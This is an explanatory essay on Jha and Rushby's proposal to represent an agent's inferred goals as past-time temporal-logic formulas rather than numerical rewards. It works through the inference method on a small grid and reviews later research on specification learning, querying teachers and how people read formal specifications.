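# Jha and Rushby on logical intentions versus numerical rewards in AI

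## What the paper claims and the ideas it rests on

In *Inferring and Conveying Intentionality* (2019), Susmit Jha and John Rushby argue that an AI agent watching someone carry out a task should represent that person's goal as a logical formula. Machine-learning researchers usually represent it as a numerical reward, a score that an agent adds up and tries to maximize. Jha and Rushby prefer a formula because an agent can reason about it, combine it with other goals and communicate it to a partner, and they think numerical rewards are poorly suited to all three.

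Jha and Rushby wrote this seven-page paper while working in the Computer Science Laboratory of SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California. They presented it at "Towards Conscious AI Systems", a symposium at Stanford on 25–27 March 2019, and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in July 2022. Jha's research combines machine learning with formal methods, the branch of computer science that builds mathematical models of systems and uses a computer to check their properties. According to DARPA's staff page *Susmit Jha*, he joined DARPA, the US defence research agency, as a programme manager in August 2025. Rushby has been at SRI since 1983, and his home page, *John Rushby*, lists his main interest as the design and assurance of systems where safety or security is critical. In formal methods, a statement of what a system ought to do is normally already a formula, which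 partly explains the form of their proposal.

### Consciousness and teamwork

Jha and Rushby begin their argument with consciousness rather than rewards. They observe that most theories of consciousness name a mechanism that causes or accompanies it, but leave open what it is for. They instead postulate that consciousness serves one particular human ability, shared intentionality, which they describe as teamwork with shared goals and plans. They then ask what mechanism could deliver that ability and how AI might approximate it.

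Jha and Rushby take the term from Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005), whose *Understanding and sharing intentions* compares human children with great apes. The psychologists' definition is stricter than "teamwork" suggests. The partners must respond to each other, each must have the goal that *we* do the thing together, and both must know this. They must also fit their plans together closely enough that each understands both roles. For example, if one holds a box steady while the other cuts it open, either could help with the other's part.

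Tomasello and colleagues distinguish forming joint goals from reading someone's intentions, which begins early. In one experiment they describe, an adult handed toys across a table to infants but sometimes failed to deliver one, either because he was keeping it for himself or because he tried and couldn't. Infants of nine months and older showed more impatience when he was unwilling than when he was unable; six-month-olds did not. So a child in its first year can recognize a goal from a failed attempt. The psychologists argue that great apes also understand the basics of goal-directed action but do not form joint goals.

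Tomasello's account is awkward for Jha and Rushby because inferring a formula from demonstrations is intention reading, which he says apes can do too. Only the second half of their proposal, in which agents convey goals and correct each other's guesses, moves towards sharing intentions.

Jha and Rushby use two characters, Alice and Bob, to explain how people share goals. A goal forms in Alice's brain as a pattern of chemical and electrical activity. She cannot give Bob that pattern directly, so she abstracts its salient parts into a concise description and conveys it by demonstration, mime or language. Bob "concretizes" the description, turning it back into activity in his own brain, which makes him more likely to act to advance the goal. Alice also has to fit the description to what Bob already knows, which requires a theory of mind, a working picture of someone else's knowledge and point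 of view.

The resulting mind has two levels, which Jha and Rushby match to the dual-process theories of psychology. The lower level, System 1, is fast and unconscious and produces most behaviour. The upper level, System 2, is slow and deliberate. They postulate that consciousness belongs to the upper level, which makes, interprets and exchanges short descriptions of goals and plans.

To mime a task or talk about it, Alice must already have the description in mind, but the lower level might drive a demonstration directly. Jha and Rushby cite the familiar remark "I cannot explain it, but I can show you how to do it." They add that Alice may arrive at her own description in the same way, by rehearsing the task in her head and observing what she does. She would then use the same procedure, from behaviour to description, to understand both herself and other agents. It would also combine two existing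 kinds of AI, with deep learning as the lower level and automated logical reasoning as the upper.

### The 2017 workshops

The idea that consciousness exists to make communicable descriptions appeared a few months before the paper, in the report on eight one-week workshops that SRI held between 15 May and 11 August 2017. Forty-seven people, including the philosopher David Chalmers and the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, met to assess whether a machine could become conscious and what would follow if one did.

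Rushby and Sanchez wrote up the results a year later in *Technology and Consciousness* (2018) and found them discouraging. They counted dozens of theories, most of them incompatible with one another, and complained that few address what consciousness does. They ended their survey by suggesting that two people need similar models of some part of the world to cooperate, and that the function of consciousness may be to turn unconscious models into succinct descriptions that can be shared with others. In their 2019 paper, Jha and Rushby take up this suggestion and look for a mechanism.

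Their report also gives some evidence for a lower level that acts and an upper level that describes. In 1985 Benjamin Libet asked people to choose when to press a button and to note when they made the decision. Recordings showed significant brain activity about 300 milliseconds before the time they reported. Other researchers studied patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. They showed an instruction such as "touch your foot" to the right half only, then asked the patient to explain the action. The speech centre is in the left half and had no access to the instruction, so the patients made up a reason and believed it.

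Rushby and Sanchez call both experiments old and rather crude, and acknowledge that Libet's has many critics. The second experiment also raises a concern about the 2019 proposal, because an agent that works out its own goals by observing its behaviour, as Alice may do, can sincerely describe them incorrectly.

The symposium came out of the workshops. ISPR's *Call*, the International Society for Presence Research's reprint of the call for papers, lists an organising committee of five. At least three of them had attended the workshops in 2017: Patrick Lincoln of SRI, Antonio Chella and David Gamez. Jha is not listed among the attendees. The paper's inference method comes from a 2018 paper he wrote with four other colleagues on learning task specifications from demonstrations.

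### Intentionality, intentions and what the experiment tests

Philosophers use "intentionality" for the power of a mental state to be about something, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns against confusing it with "intention" in the ordinary sense. Believing that a battery is flat and fearing that it is flat both have intentionality. Intending to recharge it does too, but differs from the other two in that it leads to action. Rushby and Sanchez give the same warning in a footnote to their report.

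The 2019 paper nevertheless moves from "Intentionality" in its title to "Logical Intentions" in its subtitle. Some of this is harmless, since shared intentionality in Tomasello's sense already concerns goals and intentions. But it narrows the subject, because the method infers what an agent is trying to do and leaves aside what the agent believes, fears or prefers. Jha and Rushby's formulas also fall short of what Tomasello and colleagues call an intention, which is a goal together with a chosen plan. A formula gives conditions that behaviour must meet but no plan for meeting them.

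The paper's one experiment doesn't test the postulate about consciousness either. In it, a program recovers the rules a demonstrator follows on a grid of coloured squares by looking for the formula that the demonstrations satisfy much more often than random movement would. The program would return the same formula whether or not human teamwork depends on consciousness.

Rushby and Sanchez had already raised the difficulty that humans may need consciousness to build shared intentionality while machines achieve it by other means, much as aircraft fly without flapping their wings. In that case, even a machine that shared goals perfectly would be no evidence for or against the postulate. Rushby later expanded the idea into a full theory, and in *On Computational Mechanisms for Shared Intentionality* (2023) he writes that he knows of no way to confirm or refute its central speculation about consciousness.

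Because of this independence, a reader who thinks the postulate is false, or too vague to be true or false, can still ask whether formulas represent goals better than rewards do. That is a computer science question, and understanding it requires only a few terms.

### The terms, on a small grid

Picture a robot on nine squares. It starts in the north-west corner and can move one square north, south, east or west.

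| | West | Centre | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | start (white) | white | white |
| Middle | blue (water) | red (lava) | white |
| South | brown (drying) | white | yellow (recharge) |

The robot should reach yellow without touching red. If it steps on blue, it gets wet and must dry off on brown before it recharges. Jha and Rushby use the same colours and rules in their experiment.

The robot's *state* is the square it stands on, and an *action* is a move. A *trajectory* is a finite sequence of states and actions, and a *demonstration* is a trajectory produced by someone attempting the task. Three trajectories will do here:

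- The dry route goes east, east, south, south, and reaches yellow over white squares only.
- The drying route goes south, south, east, east, crossing blue and then brown on the way to yellow.
- The wet route goes south onto blue, back north, and then follows the dry route. The robot arrives at yellow still wet.

The first two obey the rules and the third breaks them.

A *scalar reward* assigns a number to each state or action, and the agent tries to maximise the total. Suppose the robot gets 10 for arriving at yellow, loses 10 for touching red, and loses 1 for any other move. The dry and drying routes each earn 7. The wet route earns 5, which is lower only because the route is longer.

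This reward is *Markovian*, meaning it depends only on the current state and action. The dry and wet routes end with the same move, south from the white square onto yellow, so any Markovian reward must be the same for that move on both routes. A designer could try subtracting 5 for blue and adding it back on brown, but then the robot could step on and off the brown square and gain 5 each time. Adding a wet-or-dry marker to the state would make the rule Markovian again, provided the designer knows beforehand that wetness matters.

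In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a learner sees demonstrations and infers what reward or goal the demonstrator is pursuing. In the classical form, the learner assumes that the demonstrator is roughly maximising some unknown reward, and looks for a reward that would explain the behaviour. After watching a few robots avoid the red square and stop on the yellow one, it might settle on numbers much like those above. The reward need only fit the behaviour approximately, because demonstrators make mistakes and wheels slip.

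Jha and Rushby keep this set-up, but their learner looks for a *specification*, a logical formula that each trajectory either satisfies or violates. They treat this as a reward too, worth 1 if the whole trajectory satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not. The contrast in their subtitle is therefore less stark than it sounds, since they reject only rewards that score steps separately and give an agent no logical structure to reason over.

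They write the formulas in *past-time temporal logic*, a logic about what has happened so far. It has the usual "and", "not" (written ¬) and "if … then", along with three operators for the past:

- H means "always so far". H ¬red is true at the end of a trajectory if the robot has never been on red.
- O means "at least once". O yellow is true if the robot has been on yellow at some point.
- S means "since". ¬blue S brown is true if the robot has been on brown at some point and has not been on blue since then.

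All three routes satisfy the first two formulas. The drying route satisfies the third, and the wet route violates it. But the dry route also violates it, because that robot never touches brown. The drying rule therefore needs another condition: if the robot is on yellow and has at some point been on blue, then ¬blue S brown.

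## Inferring an intention as a logical formula

Putting H in front of that condition gives the complete drying rule: H((yellow ∧ O blue) ⇒ (¬blue S brown)), where ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "if … then". The dry and drying routes satisfy the rule, and the wet route breaks it on its last move.

Jha and Rushby want a program to infer the rule from demonstrations. They borrow a method from *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017), which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018. The program starts with a list of formulas, called the candidate set. It weights each formula by how well it explains the demonstrations and returns the one with the highest weight.

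### Scoring a formula

The weight depends on the number of demonstrations, n, and two rates. The success rate p is the share of demonstrations that satisfy the formula. The random rate q is the probability that uniformly random actions would satisfy it.

On the nine-square grid, there are 256 possible sequences of four moves. Six of these end on yellow, so O yellow has a random rate of 6/256, or 2.3%. Four of the six cross the lava in the centre, which leaves 2/256, or 0.8%, for H ¬red ∧ O yellow. A demonstrator who satisfies this formula every time is probably doing so on purpose, since random moves satisfy it only once in 128 tries on average.

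To turn this intuition into a weight, suppose a demonstrator is attempting some formula φ and succeeds with probability p. Many patterns of behaviour fit that description. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues choose among them by the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out distribution that agrees with the known facts and so assumes as little else as possible. The probability of a trajectory ξ is then

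Pr(ξ) = w(ξ) × exp(λφ(ξ)) / Z.

Here w(ξ) is the probability that the world responds to the actions in ξ with the states in ξ, and φ(ξ) is 1 if the trajectory satisfies the formula and 0 if not. The number λ sets the overall success probability to p, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Because φ(ξ) has only two possible values, the exponential does too. The model therefore multiplies the chance of every satisfying trajectory by one factor and that of every violating trajectory by another. Solving for the two factors removes λ and Z:

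- Pr(ξ) = r(ξ) × p/q if ξ satisfies the formula
- Pr(ξ) = r(ξ) × (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it does not

where r(ξ) is the probability that random actions would produce ξ. As a check, random actions satisfy the formula with total probability q, and multiplying that by p/q gives p, as it should.

For n independent demonstrations, the probabilities multiply. The r(ξ) terms are the same whichever formula is under consideration, so they cancel in any comparison. What remains is p/q once for each success and (1 − p)/(1 − q) once for each failure, which comes to exp(n × KL(p‖q)), with

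KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart. This step treats the observed share of successes as the demonstrator's true success rate, which is a rough estimate with only five demonstrations.

The divergence is still the same for a formula and its negation, so five demonstrators who all avoid lava would support "avoid lava" and "touch lava" equally. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore assume that demonstrators do at least as well as chance, and they give any formula with p below q a weight of zero. They treat the other candidates as equally plausible beforehand (a uniform prior), so the choice among them depends only on the weight.

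Some invented figures for five demonstrations show how this behaves:

| Demonstrations satisfying the formula | Random rate q | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.05 | 20⁵ = 3.2 million |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05 | about 13,800 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.02 | 50⁵ = 312.5 million |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001 | about 34.6 million |

A single failure cuts the weight by a factor of about 230 but doesn't rule the formula out. This tolerance matters to Jha and Rushby, who complain that earlier methods for extracting specifications from behaviour could not handle noise. The third formula is stricter than the first, since random actions satisfy it less often, and its weight is about 98 times as great. So among formulas that fit the same demonstrations, the strictest has the greatest weight. The last formula fits only three demonstrations, but it is strict enough to have a greater weight than the first, which fits all five.

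Preferring strict formulas is reasonable up to a point, because if the demonstrators only wanted to reach yellow, it would be a coincidence that all five also avoided the lava. But the strictest possible formula is one that only the five demonstrated trajectories satisfy, and the weight would favor it over any sensible description of the task. The method works because nobody puts such a formula in the candidate set, so whoever chooses the candidates has already done part of the inference.

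### Searching the candidates

Finding p is easy because the program only has to check each demonstration against the formula. Finding q exactly means counting all the trajectories that satisfy the formula, a #P-complete problem that is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. The search therefore tries to compute q as seldom as possible, using the preference for strict formulas as a shortcut.

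Suppose one formula implies another, as H ¬red ∧ O yellow implies O yellow. Every trajectory that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, so the first formula's random rate can't be higher than the second's. If the same demonstrations satisfy both, the first must score at least as well, and the program can ignore the second without computing its q.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues arrange the candidates in a graph, with arrows from stricter formulas to the looser ones they imply. The formula "false", which no trajectory satisfies, is at the bottom, and "true", which every trajectory satisfies, is at the top. The program works upwards from "false" and counts how many demonstrations satisfy each formula. If the count is the same as for a stricter formula directly below, the program moves on to the next formula. Otherwise it computes q and keeps the formula if its weight is the best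 so far.

### The grid-world experiment

The experiment uses a larger version of the nine-square grid. The program received five demonstrations and searched 930 candidates. These included some odd alternatives, such as a rule that the robot must be wet before it enters lava. The search computed 172 random rates, about 18% of the number that checking every candidate would need, and took about 95 seconds. The result was

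(H ¬red ∧ O yellow) ∧ H((yellow ∧ O blue) ⇒ (¬blue S brown)).

In words, the robot has never touched lava, has reached a recharging square at least once, and has never recharged while wet. This is exactly the intended task. Jha and Rushby point out that some of the demonstrations also fit a wrong explanation, that the robot is supposed to get wet and then dry itself before it recharges, but the program did not infer it.

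But the program inferred less than Jha and Rushby's 2019 paper suggests. In the original experiment, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues specified in advance that the robot had to reach yellow and avoid red. They built each of the 930 candidates by joining this requirement to one further rule, so the first bracket of the formula was certain to appear in the answer. The program inferred only the second bracket, the drying rule. Jha and Rushby print the whole formula as the inferred requirement and do not mention that the first bracket was an input.

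The drying rule is the harder half of the task because it depends on history, and the method is meant to be good at adding a new rule to an old one. Still, the program in this experiment completed a partial specification rather than discovering a whole one. The experiment also provides little evidence about failed demonstrations, since all five satisfied the full task.

### Demonstrators who react to chance

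The likelihood at the start of the derivation is wrong when the world is unpredictable, because it reweights whole trajectories, which include what the world does as well as what the robot does. If wind sometimes pushes the robot off course, the model gives extra weight to trajectories in which the wind happened to help, as if the demonstrator had known about each gust in advance.

The 2018 model suits worlds in which every action has a fixed result, and agents that choose all their actions beforehand and do not react to events. A person carrying a glass of water across a room does react, and so does a robot that steers back after a gust. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019; published in 2020) describes this limitation and corrects it.

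Their replacement is maximum *causal* entropy, which selects the most spread-out behaviour in which each action depends only on what has already happened. The calculation runs backwards from the end of the task. A finished trajectory has some value θ if it satisfies the formula and zero otherwise. When the environment determines the next step, the program averages the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. When the agent chooses, the program gives better actions exponentially higher probabilities. It adjusts θ until the predicted success rate matches the demonstrator's, then scores a demonstration by the probability of each choice along the way, so sensible choices still reveal the goal even if bad luck leads to failure.

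Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia compared the causal model with the 2018 model on a single failed demonstration. The agent was trying to reach yellow and avoid red (lava) on a grid where each move had a 1 in 32 chance of slipping, and they set the expected success rate at 0.9. The causal model made the true task more than three times as likely as "avoid lava" alone, "reach yellow" alone or no goal. The 2018 model ranked the true task last, below even no goal.

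The two-valued formula explains that ranking. A failed demonstration multiplies a formula's weight by (1 − p)/(1 − q), here 0.1/(1 − q), however purposeful the attempt was. This factor is smallest for strict formulas because they have the smallest q. So when the only demonstration is a failure, the method penalizes the strict formulas it would otherwise prefer.

In a second test they used six demonstrations of the full task with a limit of ten moves. In one of them the robot kept slipping and couldn't dry off in time, and nobody told the program which one had failed. The log-likelihood was 27 higher under the true task than under no goal, and 15 higher under the runner-up, which left out the lava rule. That makes the demonstrations about 160,000 times as probable under the true task as under the runner-up. However, they compared only eight hand-picked formulas.

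Using the causal model requires calculating how an agent would behave under each candidate formula, which takes time exponential in the length of the task if done directly. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia reduce this to polynomial time by merging equivalent situations. But the weight no longer depends only on p and q, so the proof behind the 2018 search does not apply. They leave open how to choose which formulas to test, and they consider good prior probabilities essential to avoid overfitting.

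Jha and Rushby used the uncorrected formula in the paper they presented in March 2019, although they describe the demonstrator's world as stochastic. Their grid-world result probably still holds, since there is no mention of slipping in either account of it. The correction matters more for the everyday tasks they have in mind, such as handing over a glass of water or crossing a street.

### Relaxing the other assumptions

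Three other assumptions remain: someone has listed the candidate formulas, someone has supplied symbols such as "yellow", and the learner sees every state correctly. Later researchers have relaxed each one, but none of the systems below drops all three.

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the list of candidates with a search through finite automata, simple machines that read a sequence of colours and accept or reject it. There are infinitely many automata, so the program needs a way to guess which to try next. It starts with a simple one and looks for the step in a demonstration that would be most surprising if that automaton represented the task.

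In their example, a robot slips into water and then detours to a brown square. The detour is odd if the task is only to reach yellow and avoid red, because a shorter route was open. The program therefore marks the shorter route as a failure and looks for small automata that reject it, which leads to the drying rule. The score penalises large automata, which partly protects the search against the overfitting that the 2018 weight allows.

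Given prior knowledge about yellow and red, the program found a probable automaton from one incomplete demonstration in fewer than six iterations. This took 353 seconds, compared with 820 seconds when trying automata in order of size. With two complete demonstrations and no prior knowledge, it took 542 seconds, compared with 617. The automata it found included the drying rule but differed from the true task in ways that the grid made almost impossible to detect.

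Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of demonstrations. The nine-square grid has the same problem. Only two four-move routes reach yellow without touching lava, and both obey the drying rule. Adding the rule to H ¬red ∧ O yellow therefore changes neither p nor q, and no number of four-move demonstrations could reveal it. The learner would need to see longer demonstrations or ask questions, as in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026).

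Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, also learn automata, and criticise the 2018 search as slow because it has so many formulas to explore. Their program turns the demonstrations into a large tree and repeatedly merges branches that look alike. A person supplies a safety rule, and the program skips any merge that could break it, so the automaton provably never accepts an unsafe trajectory. The proof requires every demonstration to be safe. The method also assumes that every demonstration succeeds, so it lacks the tolerance for failed demonstrations that the 2018 weight provides.

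In the grid world, a sensor reports "yellow" or "red" directly. Robots more often have continuous measurements, so someone has to decide how close to the lava counts as touching it. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns such thresholds together with the formula by alternating between two programs. One generates formulas by swapping and mutating their parts, to find rules that the expert always obeys and the robot's current behaviour breaks. The other trains the robot to obey the latest rule. In a navigation task, the true rule kept the robot more than 0.2 units from any red region, and *ILCL* learned a threshold of 0.205 from 20 demonstrations.

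Across four tasks, trajectories that fully obeyed the learned formulas broke the true rule 7.8% of the time on average. Training a robot to follow the formulas in new surroundings was harder. A robot inserting a peg into holes tilted at unfamiliar angles violated the true rule in 63.3% of trials. Cho and colleagues explain that a single bad moment counts as a violation and that their training method does not strictly enforce the rule. A person must also still choose the measurements for the program, such as the distance to the nearest red region.

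Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, present a system that also learns the symbols themselves, from images of 64 by 64 pixels. A neural network sorts the images into symbols while the system learns an automaton over those symbols. The system generally earned more reward than standard recurrent networks, and it made little difference whether the automaton was allowed 5 states or 30. But it learns from rewards rather than demonstrations, so somebody must already be able to score the task. The researchers also gave it the correct number of symbols, five, which they admit is unrealistic.

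The 2018 method allows for demonstrators who fail, but it assumes that sensors record their behaviour correctly. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) assumes that each recording may contain up to a known number of wrong readings. Its program searches for a short formula that agrees with each recording after changing at most that number of readings. Unlike the 2018 method, this method needs labelled examples of both good and bad behaviour.

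By their own count, the program recovered part of the temporal structure in five of six test formulas. It recovered none of the six exactly. In a separate test with an air-conditioning system, the true rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the cooling is on at the next step. With at most one wrong reading per recording, the program returned the rule, in three of four cases, that whenever the cooling is on, the room is occupied. This reverses the true rule and omits the temperature, so a controller that followed it could leave the cooling off in a hot, occupied room.

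## Conveying an intention and asking about one

A learner that only watches cannot choose what it sees, and the demonstrations may never involve an important rule. Jha and Rushby therefore want agents to help each other, an idea in their 2019 paper that goes beyond the 2018 method. They pose two questions. In the first, Alice is teaching Bob a task and has to find and correct a gap in what he has inferred. In the second, Alice is the learner and seeks behaviour from Bob that will make his intention clear. Jha and Rushby work through a scenario but report no experiment.

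### Comparing two formulas

Both questions require Alice to know how close a rival formula comes to the current favourite. Jha and Rushby compare the formulas' weights:

D(φ, φ′) = ln(Pr(φ) / Pr(φ′)) = KL(p‖q) − KL(p′‖q′)

Here p and q are the success rate and random rate of φ, and p′ and q′ are those of φ′. A large positive D means the demonstrations favour φ, while a D near zero means they support both formulas about equally. Jha and Rushby leave out the number of demonstrations, so the right-hand side is strictly the log ratio per demonstration. They also leave out the rule that a formula with p below q has zero weight.

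Jha and Rushby call D a divergence, but swapping the two formulas reverses its sign, so it can be negative and isn't a distance. It also compares how well two formulas fit the demonstrations, not how much they disagree about behaviour. On the nine-square grid with four moves, "avoid red, reach yellow" has the same p and q with or without the drying rule, so D is zero. But D is also zero for two wordings of the same formula, and then Alice has nothing to ask about.

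Alice also needs to know what Bob has concluded. Jha and Rushby assume that both agents run the same inference, so she can run it on the demonstrations Bob has seen to work out his conclusion. This is a strong assumption, because the result depends on the candidate set as well as the program. If Bob's candidate set lacks the drying rule, Alice may believe she has taught it to him when he could never have inferred it. Jha and Rushby leave the case of agents with different background knowledge for later work.

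### The scenario, with numbers

In the scenario, Bob's demonstrations never touch blue or brown. Jha and Rushby say that Alice infers "avoid red, reach yellow", or H ¬red ∧ O yellow. She also considers a rival formula that adds O blue, so that the robot must step in water at least once. To find out whether Bob means this, she demonstrates a route that crosses blue and recharges without drying off. Bob infers her formula from her behaviour, decides that it is wrong and gives more demonstrations. They continue until Alice infers the full task, including the drying rule.

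Jha and Rushby give no figures for this exchange, but the nine-square grid can supply some. Suppose Bob demonstrates the dry route five times, and compare three formulas over four moves:

| Formula | Demonstrations satisfying it | Random rate q | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid red, reach yellow | 5 of 5 | 2/256 | 128⁵ = 34 billion |
| The same, and touch blue at least once | 0 of 5 | 1/256 | 0 |
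| The same, and never touch blue | 5 of 5 | 1/256 | 256⁵ = 1.1 trillion |

The rival formula that Alice considers has a weight of zero because no demonstration satisfies it, so D is infinite. Even without the zero-weight rule, D would be about 4.8 per demonstration, which gives odds of more than 30 billion to one over five demonstrations, so Alice has no reason to ask about this formula.

Alice has a better reason to believe that water is forbidden. "Never touch blue" fits every demonstration and has 32 times the weight of the formula that Jha and Rushby say she infers. D between the two formulas is −0.69 per demonstration. The size of the grid doesn't matter much here. If no demonstration touches blue, adding H ¬blue leaves p unchanged and lowers q wherever random moves could cross water on the way to success, so the method favours the stricter formula. She could avoid this conclusion only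 if H ¬blue were missing from the candidate set, which would be odd because it has the same form as the lava rule, H ¬red.

The way Alice asks is also a problem. She acts out a formula she doesn't believe, and Bob concludes that she has inferred it, because he sees only her behaviour and can't tell whether she is asking a question or making a mistake.

### Asking about a disagreement

Alice can avoid both problems by taking two formulas that still fit, finding a trajectory that satisfies one and violates the other, and asking Bob whether that trajectory would be acceptable. The three routes on the nine-square grid are enough to separate the formulas in the scenario:

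| Formula | Dry route | Drying route | Wet route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid red, reach yellow | satisfies | satisfies | satisfies |
| The same, and touch blue at least once | violates | satisfies | satisfies |
| The same, and never touch blue | satisfies | violates | violates |
| The same, and dry off before recharging | satisfies | satisfies | violates |

Bob's demonstrations of the dry route already count against the second formula. If he then approves the drying route and rejects the wet one, only the full task is left. Alice performs this kind of wet route in the scenario, so she happens to ask a good question, but she needs Bob to answer "no" and doesn't need a theory about what she believes.

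One more demonstration would convey part of Bob's intention. If he adds one drying route to his five dry ones, the odds on "never touch blue" move from 32 to 1 in favour to about 60 to 1 against. But he can't show Alice that the wet route is wrong by demonstrating only correct behaviour.

In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Rajarshi Roy and Xiaowei Huang describe a learner they built that asks such questions. The program lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the answers so far. It picks one as its current guess and looks for a sequence of events on which that guess and another formula disagree. The teacher only has to label the sequence acceptable or unacceptable, and either answer eliminates at least one formula. If no such sequence exists, the two formulas are equivalent and the program drops the second without asking.

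Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 target formulas with a simulated teacher. It started with labels for ten sequences and had up to 5.1 million candidates to consider. When it checked all rivals, it found every target, asking an average of 6.2 further questions if it could ask about any sequence of events. In simulated environments, where it could ask only about sequences that could actually happen, it averaged 2.5 further questions, but it could not distinguish a target from formulas that differed from it only on impossible sequences. In a taxi environment, for instance, it could not tell "deliver the passenger" from "pick up the passenger, then deliver", because a taxi can't deliver a passenger it hasn't picked up.

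One of their results bears directly on Alice's plan to look for rivals with a low divergence. A less thorough version of the program stopped if none of the three top-ranked rivals led to a question. When it ranked the rivals by how closely their behaviour matched the current guess, it found the target in 64 of 100 runs without an environment. Ranking the most different rivals first raised this to 100. The closest rivals were often just the current guess written differently, so the program ran out of questions too early.

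The teacher could also give hints, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery". Correct hints cut the number of questions by up to 16%. Wrong hints did not harm the full search if the program used them only to decide which rivals to check first. If it used them to narrow the search, its success rate fell to between 54% and 74%.

Roy and Huang's simulated teacher never mislabels a sequence, but a person might, and a single wrong label would permanently eliminate the true formula. So this method gives up the tolerance for noise that Jha and Rushby wanted from inverse reinforcement learning. Roy and Huang leave human teachers and wrong labels to future work. People may also find it easier to compare two trajectories than to judge one. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) lets the learner ask for both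 kinds of answer.

A language model can answer some of the questions instead. *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) returns to the lava, water and drying task with two demonstrations and a written description. The program asks a language model whether particular sequences of colours are acceptable, and the model answers "yes", "no" or "unsure". A search based on the demonstrations fills in the rest.

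Without the language model, the search reached its limit before finding an automaton that scored as well as the true task. Results generally improved with more questions, and many runs found the exact task. But the model wasn't enough by itself, since the program needed 5 to 15 rounds of analysing the demonstrations even when the description contained all three rules. Letting the model answer "unsure" also helped, because when it had to choose between "yes" and "no", it made up answers that added spurious rules. Asking only about sequences on which the remaining candidates disagreed worked at least as well as L\*, the classic algorithm for learning automata by asking questions.

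### People as teachers and readers

Jha and Rushby want their agents to work with humans too, so Alice or Bob may be a person. In that case, their assumption that both partners infer intentions in the same way is a claim about human psychology.

The 2018 method treats a demonstration as someone doing a task, but people behave differently when they are teaching. In *Showing versus Doing*, a study that dates from 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a grid with three possible goals. They told some participants to reach a goal and others to show a partner where it was. Those showing a partner chose a path that made the goal obvious early in an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for those told only to reach it.

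In a second experiment with another 60 people, some tile colours were safe and others lost people points. People showing the task made detours over the safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people simply doing the task.

Ho and colleagues explain this with a model in which the teacher simulates the learner. The teacher prefers trajectories from which an observer would probably infer the right reward:

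P(trajectory | reward) ∝ P(observer infers reward | trajectory)^α

The number α sets how strongly the teacher favours the most informative trajectories. Favouring such trajectories is close to what Jha and Rushby ask of Alice when she corrects a gap in Bob's understanding. A model of teaching with this preference predicted people's demonstrations better than a model of efficient planning did.

A standard inverse reinforcement learning program also learned the rewards better from showing than from doing. However, Ho and colleagues had ruled out positive rewards for every tile except the goal, so the program could not infer that a teacher who lingered on orange tiles liked orange. A learner with O blue among its candidates has no such restriction. Because it prefers strict formulas and random moves would seldom produce the same detour as the teacher's, it could mistake a detour meant to help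 it for a requirement.

Teaching also works better when the teacher checks what the learner has understood. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024), people learned from demonstrations and then took tests. Those whose lessons adapted fully to their answers chose better behaviour than those whose lessons did not adapt, with the same median number of interactions. This supports Jha and Rushby's idea of finding a gap and correcting it, although here the teacher found the gap by testing people, without assuming that they reason as it does.

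Instructions also help people infer a goal. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) showed 120 people animations of a human and a robot working together to fetch one of four gems. Half of the participants also saw an instruction such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" They identified the goal sooner and with less uncertainty than those who saw only the movements.

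One way to convey an intention to a person is to show them the formula itself. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can check such a formula. They gave 62 people the starting position of a capture-the-flag game and a formula in signal temporal logic, which can express conditions on measurements and times. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win. If not, they had to say whether no plan could satisfy it or some satisfying plans could lose.

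Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly on average. Half of the formulas guaranteed a win, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. People tended to give that answer, and most often went wrong on formulas that permitted a loss, which are the ones a safety check needs to catch. Translating the symbols into English or drawing the formula as a decision tree made no significant difference. Participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were equally confident in their right and wrong answers.

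Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed people can interpret formal specifications. None tested the claim on anyone other than its authors. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up by the same laboratory with training exercises. Accuracy averaged 65%, and neither the exercises nor feedback on them made a significant difference.

Machines can still check formulas reliably, but these results make it unsafe to assume that a person who approves a formula has understood it. Siu and colleagues suggest showing example behaviour alongside the formula, or asking people to choose among several formulas. When they reanalysed an earlier study of people trained in temporal logic, they found better scores for judging whether one particular sequence satisfied a formula, though that task had two possible answers instead of three. Asking Bob about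 one trajectory is therefore probably a better use of his time than asking him to approve a formula.

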